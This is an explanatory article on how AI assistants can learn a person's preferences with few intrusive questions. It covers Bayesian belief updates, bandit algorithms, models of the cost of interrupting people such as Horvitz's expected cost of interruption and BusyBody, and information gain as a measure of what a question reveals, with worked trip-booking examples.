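# Eliciting human preferences with few intrusive questions

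## The problem: learning what someone wants without asking too much

Preference elicitation is finding out what a person wants so that someone else can act on it. Doctors do it before choosing a treatment, and travel agents do it before booking a trip. Software now does it too, since people use language models for shopping, writing and errands. The *principal* is the person or group an AI system acts for, and whose preferences it has to learn. A *probe* is anything the system does to the principal to learn those preferences, such as asking a direct question or changing something in front of them and watching for a reaction. A probe is *intrusive* if it takes the principal's attention or disturbs what they are doing, so nearly every direct question is at least slightly intrusive.

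A system needs to ask questions because requests are incomplete. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating, or what kind of wood the table is. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, but the assistant can't tell that from the request. The user couldn't solve this by writing more carefully, because a request that specified every object and shadow would contain almost as much information as the picture itself.

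An assistant doesn't need to ask the user about everything it doesn't know. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes that an assistant should look up an order number or a refund policy itself, but ask the user about a colour, a shipping speed or a choice among several acceptable options. An assistant can also be uncertain about preferences in more than one way. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) uses the example of an assistant that controls window blinds. It may not know whether the person usually wants them closed in the afternoon sun, or it may know that but be unsure whether the person is working at the screen right now. Each gap needs a different question. If the uncertainty comes from a sensor that is briefly unreliable, waiting for another reading may be better than interrupting the person.

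### Silent guessing and constant asking

The simplest policy is never to ask. M R and colleagues measured how much an assistant misses under this policy. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and fifteen details from each, and had an assistant built on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, reconstruct the full description from the shortened request. Without asking questions, it recovered 14.8% of the hidden details. When it could ask one question for each hidden detail, and a simulated user answered them all, the same model recovered only 27.7%. After training on which questions to ask, it recovered 78.2%.

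Current models often guess instead of asking. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on a task in which a helper gives instructions for placing pieces. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, asked for clarification in 6.2% of the turns that used images and 8.8% of those that used text. Models don't need to ask when the instructions are clear, so it is more informative to look at the turns that went wrong. The older GPT-5 asked more often, and in the image version it asked on 22.3% of the turns where the recorded placement was wrong, compared with 11.1% where it was right. It still didn't ask on more than three quarters of the wrong turns. More reasoning does not seem to help. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning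 effort, and appeared to use the extra reasoning to polish an answer.

Programming may be an exception. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about a usage study by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That comparison doesn't show whether its questions were worth asking.

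The opposite policy is to ask about everything, but people don't put up with that for long. M R and colleagues also tested their assistants with 76 participants, who described a picture and could then answer up to fifteen questions about it. The participants answered a median of three per round, even though the researchers had offered a bonus for good results. Some may have stopped because they felt they had said enough, not because they were impatient.

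An agent that asks constantly also wastes most of its questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on ADAPT, a set of simulated household tasks in which an agent has to, say, cook an omelette for a simulated user with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Their agent asked only when it expected the answer to be worth more than the penalty for asking. It satisfied about half of the hidden preferences, almost the same share as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. It did about six points better when it could also see examples of other users' preferences. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1, which suggests that most of the always-asking agent's questions had almost no effect on the plan.

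### Belief, Bayes' rule and entropy

To choose between asking and acting, a system needs some record of what it does not know. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over what the principal's preferences might be. Write θ for one possible set of preferences and $b(\theta)$ for the probability that the system gives it. When the system observes a response $o$, *Bayes' rule* turns the old belief into a new one:

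$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,P(o \mid \theta')}$$

The new probability of each possibility is its old probability times the chance of this response if that possibility were true, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the assistant with the blinds starts at even odds on whether the person wants them closed, and the person raises a hand against the sun. If people who want the blinds closed do this 60% of the time and others do it 20% of the time, the products are 0.30 and 0.10. The probability that the person wants the blinds closed therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the assistant has not had to disturb them.

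The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the probability of each response under each set of preferences, which is hard to estimate. A belief built on a poor model of how people respond will be confidently wrong. With language, it is also impossible to list every possible intention, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a handful in ordinary words and then score how well each fits the conversation so far. They avoid using the model's raw probabilities because typos and text length often skew them.

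*Entropy* condenses a belief into one number for how uncertain it is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\log_2 b(\theta)$$

Entropy is zero when the system is sure and highest when every possibility is equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit.

### Bandit problems

The *bandit problem* is a standard mathematical form of the tradeoff between learning and getting on with the job. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, called *arms*, and observes a result only for the option it chooses. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks one headline for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks, which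 provides no information about the headlines it did not show. *Exploration* means trying arms to learn about them, and *exploitation* means choosing the arm that looks best given what is known so far.

*Regret* measures how well an algorithm handles the trade. It is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best option. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ that of the arm chosen in round $t$, regret after $T$ rounds is

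$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

If one headline draws clicks from 6% of visitors and another from 5%, showing the weaker one 2,000 times loses 20 clicks on average. The growth rate of regret matters most, because the loss per round shrinks towards zero only if regret grows more slowly than $T$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the algorithm keeps losing at the same rate forever.

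Three algorithms recur in the literature. *Epsilon-greedy* picks the arm with the best average so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Designers often reduce ε over time, so that the algorithm explores less as evidence comes in.

*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods add a bonus to each arm's average reward and pick the arm with the highest total. A common bonus is $\sqrt{2 \ln t / N}$, where $t$ is the total number of trials so far and $N$ is the number of trials of that arm. For a given $t$, an arm tried four times as often gets half the bonus. An arm can therefore be picked because its average reward is high or because it has rarely been tried, a principle Slivkins calls "optimism under uncertainty".

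*Thompson sampling*, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, draws one possible state of the world at random from the belief and takes the action that would be best if that state were true. The draws vary while the belief is wide, so the algorithm tries different actions, and it settles on one as the belief narrows. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* note that balancing exploration and exploitation this way needs no tuning parameter.

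Epsilon-greedy is the weakest of them in theory, because its random picks include poor arms as often as promising ones. According to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ with a well-chosen ε, while that of UCB and Thompson sampling grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000 versus 1,000. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a faster schedule for lowering ε, under which regret grows only logarithmically. But to use it, the designer needs a number smaller than the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, which is hard to find before trying the arms.

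Preference elicitation does not fit this model exactly. A click gives the news site both a reward and information, but a question to the principal gives the system only information, and an action taken for the principal may not reveal whether they liked it. In the version of the problem in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), questions are separate arms with a reward of −1, and the algorithm cannot observe the rewards of the other arms, which depend on human preferences. Both naive policies fail there. An algorithm that always takes the action with the best expected reward tends to repeat the actions it already knows about. An algorithm that keeps asking at a fixed rate has regret proportional to the number of rounds, $T$. Asking one question every ten rounds adds at least 100 units of regret over 1,000 rounds, and the total keeps growing even after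 the system knows the person well.

### A price or a budget

That −1 is a *question penalty*, a number subtracted from the system's objective each time it probes, meant to represent the burden on the person. The other common device is a *question budget*, a fixed upper limit on the number of probes. The two define different problems, so they aren't interchangeable.

When each question carries a penalty, the system asks only while the expected benefit exceeds that penalty, so it may ask many questions in a doubtful case and none in a clear one. In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, a single action earns at most 1, so a question with a penalty of 1 can be worth asking only if its benefit adds up over many later actions. The penalty can also vary between questions. In one of their experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages by length. The penalty is zero up to a set number of words, then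 rises linearly to 1 at twice that number.

A budget fixes the number of questions in advance, and the system chooses which ones to ask. M R and colleagues work this way, allowing as many questions as there are hidden details, or twice as many. Under a budget, the only drawback of asking a question is that it leaves one fewer for later, much as a shop with limited stock gives up a possible future sale with each item it sells. Slivkins treats such limits as a separate branch of bandit theory. A budget is easier to state than a penalty for each question, and easier to promise to a user. But it models a person's patience crudely, since a budget of five puts no penalty on the fifth question and forbids the sixth. A designer can also combine a budget with a penalty.

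### A trip to book

The calculations in the following sections use one small example. An assistant has to book a trip for someone who cares most about either time or money. It assigns probability 0.6 to time and 0.4 to money, and it can book a fast, expensive journey or a slow, cheap one. The booking that matches the person's priority is worth 10, and the other is worth 0.

The assistant can ask directly whether time or money matters more to the traveller. The answer is correct 80% of the time, whichever matters more, because the traveller may misread the question or reply in a hurry. The assistant can also ask whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat. It initially considers the two equally likely, and the answer is always correct, but getting the right seat is worth only 0.2. The assistant learns nothing about time or money from the seat preference.

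| | Booking question | Seat question |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does not know | Time or money | Window or aisle |
| Belief before asking | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Chance that the answer is correct | 80% | 100% |
| Value of the right choice | 10 | 0.2 |
| Value of the wrong choice | 0 | 0 |

The example includes the seat to show that the assistant can be very uncertain about something that matters little. The assistant knows less about the seat than about the journey and would get a more reliable answer by asking about it, but the answer would make very little difference. The example does not yet include a penalty for asking a question. When one is added, it will be in the same units as the 10 and the 0.2.

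Any method for choosing among such probes has to measure both how much the system learns from a probe and how much the probe burdens the person. A designer can measure learning by the bits of uncertainty an answer removes or by how much the answer could improve the booking, and the seat question shows that these two measures can disagree. A rule for when to stop asking then weighs the gain against the burden. The system can estimate the gain from its belief about the traveller's preferences and its model of how people answer, but its belief about time, money and seats doesn't include the burden on the traveller.

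## How the cost of a question to a person differs from other costs

User-interface researchers call the burden that a probe places on a person *bother*. A designer can subtract bother from a system's objective as a number, as with the other costs that learning algorithms handle, but the number is much harder to find. Those other costs include the fee companies pay annotators for each label, the machine time used for computation, and the reward that every bandit algorithm loses by exploring. Some bandit problems also include a switching cost, which applies whenever the algorithm changes arms, much as a factory pays to refit a production line for a new product.

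| Cost | Who bears it | How the designer learns its size | Can money buy more of the resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's fee | Whoever pays for the data | From the agreed rate | Yes, by hiring more annotators |
| Computing time | Whoever runs the system | By measuring it | Yes, with more machines |
| Switching cost | Whoever runs the process | From the process, usually in advance | Sometimes, for example with a second production line |
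| Reward lost by exploring | Whoever receives the rewards | By estimating it from the results of each arm | Sometimes, for example by attracting more visitors to a site |
| Bother | The principal | Indirectly, from behaviour or by asking | No |

### What makes bother different

Any bother from a question falls on the person whose preferences the assistant is trying to satisfy, so how much questions bother them is one of those preferences. Suppose two travellers ask for the same trip. One enjoys planning and would happily discuss six hotels, while the other uses an assistant to avoid thinking about hotels. If both answer the same six questions and end up with the same hotel room, the assistant has served the first traveller better. The right penalty for asking the first traveller a question may even be negative. An assistant that starts with the same fixed penalty for both assumes something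 it should learn. An annotator's fee doesn't raise this problem, because the annotator has accepted the rate and the project's objective doesn't include how much they enjoy the work.

Developers are not billed for the bother their assistants' questions cause, so they can overlook it more easily than an annotation project that goes over budget. If an assistant takes an unnecessary twenty seconds from each of a million users, they lose about 5,600 hours in total, but the developer's records may show only that the bookings got better. Users' behaviour is weak evidence of what they lost. Someone who closes a question without answering may be annoyed, but they may also have no opinion or have clicked in the wrong place.

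How much a question burdens someone also depends on when it arrives. A question about aisle seats bothers someone halfway through a difficult paragraph more than someone waiting for a bus. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), recommends that software consider delaying an action until it would distract the user less. His example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or draft the appointment. If the user ignored its question, the question disappeared after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want the help. Timing probably matters less in a chat, where the person is already looking at the screen, than for an agent that has worked alone for forty minutes and needs an answer from someone who has moved on to other work.

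A question costs a person more when they have recently answered others. The fifth question in ten minutes is more annoying than the first, even if all five are equally easy, whereas an annotator's fifth label usually earns the same fee as the first. Switching costs also depend on history, but in the usual model they depend only on the previous choice, while annoyance builds up over several questions and fades after an hour without any. People who are asked too often may also answer less carefully or leave, which affects what the system can learn from them.

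Only the traveller can say for certain whether they would rather save time or money, so an assistant can't get the answer sooner by hiring more people, as a company that needs labels can. Past bookings and other people's preferences can improve the assistant's guess, as they did for the household agent of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. The assistant's questions also compete with everything else that needs the traveller's attention. If a calendar assistant, an email assistant and a travel assistant each ask only two questions an hour, the person faces a question every ten minutes on average.

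An answer may also disclose something private. A traveller who asks for a step-free room may reveal a disability, and an answer about meals may reveal a religion. The loss of privacy can outlast the interruption by years, because the traveller can't take the answer back. Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily prevent it, since a system has to monitor what the person is doing to pick a good moment to ask.

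None of these contrasts is absolute, since annotators get tired and the price of rented computing can change from hour to hour. But people who sell labour or computing can refuse a price or ask for a higher one. A user who gets too many questions can only ignore them, change a setting if there is one, or stop using the assistant.

### The expected cost of interruption

The best-known model of how bother depends on the moment comes from Microsoft Research, where Eric Horvitz and his colleagues wanted software to decide when to show people alerts and put through calls. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), define the *expected cost of interruption* (ECI) as

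$$\text{ECI}(D) = \sum_j P(A_j \mid E)\, c(D, A_j)$$

Here $D$ is the interruption, $A_j$ is a state of attention such as concentrated work or conversation, and $E$ is the evidence about what the person is doing. The software estimates the probability of each state, multiplies it by the cost $c(D, A_j)$ of this interruption in that state, and adds up the results. An early version distinguished about fifteen states, including driving and sleeping. Its evidence included typing, the program in use, calendar entries, sounds from a microphone and the direction of the person's head. Users set the costs by saying how many dollars they would pay to avoid each interruption in each state.

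Suppose the assistant with a trip to book wants to ask whether time or money matters more, and that one unit of value in that example is worth one dollar. The traveller would pay $3 to avoid the question while concentrating, $2 during a conversation and $0.20 between tasks. The traveller has been typing steadily in one document, so the assistant gives these states probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected cost in dollars is

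$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2.52$$

Twenty minutes later the traveller closes the document and starts switching between windows. If the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the expected cost falls to $0.84. The answer would be just as useful as before, so the assistant does better by waiting until then, unless the fare is about to rise.

How the question arrives also affects its cost. In one set of estimates that Horvitz and Apacible plotted, a phone call had the highest cost of six interruptions. A small visual alert with a chime cost more than a large one without a chime, so turning off the sound could have reduced the cost.

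A known weakness of willingness to pay as a measure of annoyance is that richer people can pay more to avoid the same thing. This matters little when an assistant serves one person, but it would matter if the assistant served a group and had to decide whom to ask. Collecting the dollar amounts would also interrupt people considerably, since fifteen states and six kinds of interruption require ninety of them. Horvitz and Apacible therefore replaced the detailed states with three levels of interruptability: low, medium and high cost.

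To predict those levels, they built the Interruption Workbench, a tool that recorded people's computer activity while a camera filmed over their shoulders in their offices. Each person then watched the video and marked when their cost of interruption had changed. The researchers cut five hours of one person's data into two-second slices, trained a model on 85% of them and tested it on the rest. They did the same for a second person. The models predicted the right level for 73% of the first person's test slices and 64% of the second's. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right for 53% and 37%.

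Those scores probably overstate how well the models would predict a new day. The researchers chose the test slices at random, and the first person's level changed only about once every minute and a half. Most of that person's test slices therefore came from the same stretch of work as some of the training slices, often only seconds away.

The models also transferred badly between people. When the researchers tested each of two people's models on the other person, the models were right only 28% and 32% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common level. Pooling data from three people helped, but those three included the two people in the test, so the result doesn't show how well a pooled model would work for someone new.

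The comparison of sensors is more encouraging for privacy. The models scored 69% and 63% using only computer activity and the calendar, and adding the camera and microphone raised the score by four percentage points for one person and one for the other. But even without the camera and microphone, the system logs which programs a person uses and when they have meetings.

### Counting recent questions

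The expected cost of interruption has no term for how many questions the person has just answered. In *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998), Fleming and Cohen designed an assistant that learns how its user files email and takes into account how much it has recently bothered them. In their example, the user normally puts messages from David in one folder and messages about a hockey pool in another. When David writes about the hockey pool, the assistant gives the two folders scores of 2.272 and 2.201, based on similar past messages.

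An earlier design from MIT would probably have done nothing at this point, because its confidence would have been low. Fleming and Cohen's assistant first checks whether the choice is clear, which might mean that the best score leads by at least 10%. Here the lead is about 3%. If other software agents can't offer trustworthy advice, the assistant computes a *clarification factor*, $CF$, and asks the user when

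$$CF > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a *bother threshold* that the user sets. The clarification factor depends on how close the scores are, how important the possible actions are and how often the assistant has bothered the user recently, among other things. Fleming and Cohen leave its exact formula out of this short paper.

When the factor is too low, the assistant puts its question in a "question box", a small counter in the corner of the screen that the user can open at any time. The user chooses when to answer, so the assistant doesn't need a camera or a model of attention. This works well for filing email, but it wouldn't work for an urgent question, such as whether to buy a fare that expires tonight.

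A question can also fail to get a useful answer. *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems* bases the decision to ask on whether the user has the knowledge, is willing to provide it and would understand the request. A simplified rule along these lines is to ask when

$$q\,G > C$$

where $q$ is the probability of a usable answer, $G$ is what the answer would be worth and $C$ is the bother. If the chances that the user knows, is willing and understands are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and they are independent, then $q$ is about 0.65. The user bears some bother in the other 35% of cases too, and gets nothing for it. Fleming, in *The use of increasingly specific user models*, proposes estimating the chance that a user knows the answer from models that become more specific as the system gets to know them. People don't always know their own preferences, either.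 A traveller who has never taken a night train may not be able to say whether they would like one.

Later versions of the bother model classify users by their willingness and their state of attention, and assign a level of bother to each kind of request. One simple way to combine these with a memory of recent questions is

$$B = w\,a\,c + \sum_k c_k\,\beta^{t_k}$$

The first term is the bother of the new question alone, which is its basic level $c$ multiplied by $w$ for how unwilling the person is and $a$ for how busy they are. The sum adds the bother that remains from earlier questions, where $c_k$ is the basic level of question $k$ and $t_k$ is the number of periods since the system asked it. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each earlier question fades.

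Suppose a person has average willingness and is moderately busy, so that $w$ and $a$ are both 1, and every question has a basic level of 0.5. With no recent questions, the bother is 0.5. If the assistant asked three questions, ten, twenty and thirty minutes ago, and the effect of each fades by a fifth every ten minutes, they add about 0.98, for a total of 1.48. If the assistant waits another hour, the total falls to about 0.76. These numbers are only illustrative, and a designer would have to find the right ones for each person. But the formula shows why a question that isn't worth asking at half past nine can be worth asking at ten.

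The sum is right only if it includes every question the person has received. In *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, Cohen, Jung and colleagues extend the single-assistant model to several agents and apply it to decisions in hospital emergency rooms, where an agent may ask someone a question or ask another agent to take over the decision. If each agent counts only its own questions, all of them will underestimate how much they are bothering a busy doctor. A separate proxy agent for each person could keep a shared count, but the agents would then have to exchange more messages.

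### Asking people what an interruption costs

The dollar amounts in the expected cost of interruption come from people imagining how they would feel if interrupted. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, tested whether people give different values after trying the thing they are judging. They used a PowerPoint toolbar that appears when someone wants to highlight a phrase and suggests between one and ten font styles. Like a question from an assistant, the toolbar can save work, but the person first has to stop and read it.

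To find out how much someone values a toolbar, Hui and Boutilier gave the best case in their study a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. They then asked people to choose between always having that toolbar and a mixture, say the best case 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time. Someone who prefers the mixture values the toolbar at 0.8 or less; otherwise, they value it at 0.8 or more. Further questions with other percentages narrowed each value to a range of about 0.1. The study covered eighteen cases, which differed in the quality of the suggestions, the number of icons and the difficulty of the task.

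Thirteen people answered from descriptions and screenshots. Another eight completed ten highlighting tasks with each option before choosing, so each question required twenty tasks. Across all eighteen cases combined, the average values in the two groups differed significantly, and the people who had used the toolbars tended to value the help more. But only one case differed significantly by itself, and the groups were small. Hui and Boutilier believe the hands-on values are closer to what people really want, although they say their experiment can't establish this. They also found large differences between individuals, even for such a simple feature.

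The hands-on method took two hours, compared with half an hour for the descriptions, and people needed breaks. A shorter version, with a training session and five hands-on questions followed by descriptions, took an hour and produced a similar pattern of values. Training without the hands-on questions did not produce that pattern, and people in that group generally gave lower values than those who had only read descriptions. The researchers suggest that a short session let people feel the effort of searching through icons before they could appreciate the time saved. Something similar could happen when an assistant asks a new user how annoying its questions are, because the user has already felt the interruptions but hasn't yet taken the better trip.

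Timing the delay an interruption causes avoids relying on people's opinions, but it measures something narrower. In *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces* (2008), Hui, Gustafson and colleagues had twelve volunteers type a highlighted target letter, deal with a pop-up box and type a second letter. The time between the two letters depended mainly on whether the box overlapped the target and how opaque it was. The effect of opacity fit a straight line for half of the volunteers and a cubic curve for the other half. The researchers treat this kind of delay as an objective cost, separate from how much a person minds it, which may depend on whether they are already frustrated or easily distracted.

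Experiments can also charge real money for help. Sra (2026) charged people for both time and AI help while they solved Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Some help came when people pressed a button, and some came at intervals they had chosen, with a timer that restarted whenever they acted. Restarting the timer is a good way to avoid interrupting someone who is making progress. But Sra set the charges in advance, so they don't measure how much a person would pay to avoid an interruption.

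### Learning when someone is busy

A system can repeatedly ask people whether they are busy and learn to predict the answer, instead of asking for a value once. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) did this with a small pop-up and the sound of a harp. The user clicked "Busy" or "Not Busy", and the pop-up disappeared after a minute if they did neither. Users could limit the number of pop-ups per hour or turn them off for a while. In the background, the program recorded typing, window titles, meetings, location and whether someone was talking, and used these records to predict the answers.

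Four people at Microsoft ran the program for several weeks. On answers held back for testing, the models were right 87%, 70%, 85% and 71% of the time. These figures are hard to judge because the researchers don't report how often each person was busy. For someone who is busy 85% of the time, always guessing "busy" would be right 85% of the time. The program also recorded "busy" when a person was using the computer or talking and didn't answer a probe. That is a reasonable assumption, but it means some of the data didn't come from the user's own answers. In interviews, participants called the probes somewhat annoying.

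Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, compared four rules for deciding when BusyBody should ask people whether they were busy. They recruited 44 Microsoft employees for two weeks and analysed data from 37, with nine or ten people under each rule. The random rule asked about four times an hour by default. The uncertainty rule asked when the estimated probability that the person was busy was between 0.25 and 0.75. The cost-benefit rule asked when the expected improvement in the model's predictions outweighed the expected cost of asking. The fourth rule also weighed costs and benefits, but it could set aside old answers that no longer fitted the situation and bring them back later, which might help when someone moves between home and the office.

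| Rule | Probes per day | Share answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| Cost-benefit | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| Cost-benefit with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

People received far fewer questions under the rule with forgetting than under the other rules, and the differences were statistically significant. Each person received about 36 questions in the first week and almost none in the second. Questions also came at busy moments less often than under random probing. Users of this rule found the program less annoying than the other users did, although that result only just reached significance ($p = 0.049$).

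The accuracy figures are less impressive. People in the random group answered "busy" 73% of the time, so always guessing "busy" should have been right about 73% of the time for that group. Their trained models were right 66% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that a system can ask fewer questions without losing accuracy than that its predictions were good.

Everyone in the study also received about two random probes an hour, which the researchers used to test the models. Participants couldn't distinguish these from the others. In an eight-hour day they would add up to sixteen, more than three times the 4.7 probes a day that the best rule triggered. So the annoyance score of 4.9 comes from people who received many more probes than the rule alone would have sent, and a version without the test probes might have annoyed them less. One participant also noticed that the probes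 bothered them more when they were stressed about other things.

### Using questions to learn the cost of questions

BusyBody has to interrupt people to learn when it shouldn't interrupt them. The cost-benefit rules in Kapoor and Horvitz's study dealt with this by using the model they were training to estimate the cost of each new probe. They put the cost at $2 if the person was busy and $1 if not. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the person is busy, the expected cost of a probe in dollars is

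$$2p + 1(1-p) = 1 + p$$

On the first day, $p$ is little more than a guess, so the estimated cost of a question is least reliable when the system has the most to learn from asking.

Some of the model's mistakes can also persist because they stop the system from asking the questions that would correct them. If the model wrongly concludes that someone is always busy on Monday mornings, the estimated cost of asking then is high and the answer seems predictable, so the system doesn't ask. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because the system is more likely to interrupt someone it predicts is free and will sometimes get the answer "busy". The random test probes in the study could reveal both kinds of mistake, since they didn't depend on the model. For the same protection, a product would need to ask some questions even when its estimates weighed against asking.

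Kapoor and Horvitz chose the interruption costs of $2 and $1 themselves and used them for everyone. Their system learned when people were busy, but not how much they minded being interrupted. It could have asked them, but it would then have needed a cost for those questions too. At some point a designer has to assume a cost that nobody has measured, and it may be wrong.

A system can learn some of this by watching instead of asking. Hui and Boutilier, in *Who's Asking For Help?* (2006), estimated how frustrated, needy, distractible and independent a user was from the way they worked in a text editor. Rapid clicking and holding down a key suggested frustration, and erasing many characters suggested that the user needed help. The cost of interrupting was the sum of four terms, one for each characteristic. This keeps the model simple, but frustration then adds the same amount to the cost for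 an easily distracted person as for anyone else. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, and in their model a pause can suggest either that the user needs help or that their attention has wandered. They used data from 45 people to build a more realistic version of the model, but tested that version with only four.

Another option is to start with a model trained on other people and rely on it less as the user's own answers come in. BusyBody's developers were working on this in 2004. It would spare new users some early questions, but models transferred poorly between people in the Interruption Workbench, which suggests that the starting model could be quite wrong. Kapoor and Horvitz also suggest waiting for a quieter moment to ask how busy the user was earlier, though people may not remember accurately.

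A designer can also put most of the questions at the beginning. Of the 36 people who completed the survey after Kapoor and Horvitz's study, 24 preferred to limit the probes to a short training period, and 22 thought the effort would be worthwhile if it led to fewer interruptions later. But a system that stops asking altogether may not detect that someone has changed jobs or had a baby, which could make their old answers about when they are busy badly out of date.

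## Measuring how much a question reveals

The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of the system's belief once the answer arrives. The system has to choose the question before it hears the answer, so it averages over the answers it might get. If $b$ is the current belief and $b_o$ is the belief after answer $o$, the information gain is

$$I = H(b) - \sum_o P(o)\,H(b_o)$$

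The assistant with a trip to book starts with probabilities of 0.6 for time and 0.4 for money, which is an entropy of 0.97 bits. It expects the answer "time" with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. That answer would raise the probability of time to 0.86 and lower the entropy to 0.59 bits. The answer "money" would raise the probability of money to 0.73 and lower the entropy to 0.85 bits. Weighting each result by its probability gives an average of 0.70 bits, so the assistant gains about 0.27 bits on average by asking. A surprising answer can leave a system less sure, but the average entropy after an answer is never higher than the starting entropy.

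Information theorists call this quantity the *mutual information* between the answer and the preferences. It is symmetric, as Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, point out: the answer reveals as much about the preferences as the preferences would reveal about the answer. The system can therefore get the same number from

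$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)$$

The first term is how uncertain the system is about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it already knew their preferences $\theta$, so it measures noise in the answers. This version is often easier to compute, because a question may have only two possible answers while the preferences have thousands of possible values.

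The answer to the booking question has an entropy of 0.99 bits, because the two answers have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. Subtracting the noise, which is 0.72 bits for an answer that is right 80% of the time, again gives 0.27 bits. If the traveller always answered correctly, the assistant would learn 0.97 bits, so an error rate of one in five removes almost three quarters of the information. The seat question has two equally likely answers and no noise, so the assistant learns a full bit from it, nearly four times as much as from the booking question. However, bits don't measure how much better the trip becomes.

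A simple way to use information gain is to ask the question with the highest gain, update the belief and repeat. This method looks only one question ahead because planning the best sequence quickly becomes too hard to compute. Pallone and colleagues prove that it is still the best policy for reducing entropy, under certain assumptions and when the system can construct any alternatives. They assume, for example, that the chance of a mistaken answer depends on which option the person prefers but not on how strongly. People probably make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good.

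### When the person has to guess

The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values a person places on two options, the probability that they choose A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

When two options have equal value, the person chooses at random. They pick the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% if it is better by 3. The units have no meaning outside the model, and a designer has to fit their scale to how consistently people choose.

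Suppose the assistant shows the traveller a faster journey and a cheaper one and asks which they prefer. The faster journey is better by $d$ for someone who cares about time, and the cheaper one is better by $d$ for someone who cares about money. If $d$ is tiny, because the trains are two minutes and one dollar apart, the traveller chooses almost at random. The assistant can't predict the answer, but the answer reveals almost nothing about what the traveller cares about.

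A system that looks for unpredictable answers will ask this kind of question. *Volume removal*, a method from robotics, does so in effect. It multiplies the belief by the probability of the answer, as Bayes' rule does, but leaves out the rescaling. The total then falls from 1 to $P(o)$, and the system chooses the question with the largest expected fall:

$$V = \sum_o P(o)\,(1 - P(o))$$

With two possible answers, $V$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are equally likely, whatever the reason. A question that offers two identical options therefore gets the highest possible score. The table compares the two measures when the assistant assigns the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

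| Difference $d$ | Chance of choosing the better journey | Entropy of the answer | Noise | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.994 | 0.840 | 0.154 | 0.496 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.990 | 0.722 | 0.268 | 0.493 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.976 | 0.275 | 0.701 | 0.484 |

Volume removal ranks the questions here in exactly the wrong order. The last question yields about 400 times as much information as the first, even though its answer is slightly easier to predict.

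*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proposed information gain for teaching robots because it avoids this failure. Information gain subtracts the noise, so a question scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the person knows it. These questions are easier for people to answer, and they give the robot fewer wrong answers to learn from. In simulations and a user study, the method asked easier questions and learned faster. It doesn't ask trivial questions, such as whether the traveller would like the same seat for less money, because the system can already predict the answer.

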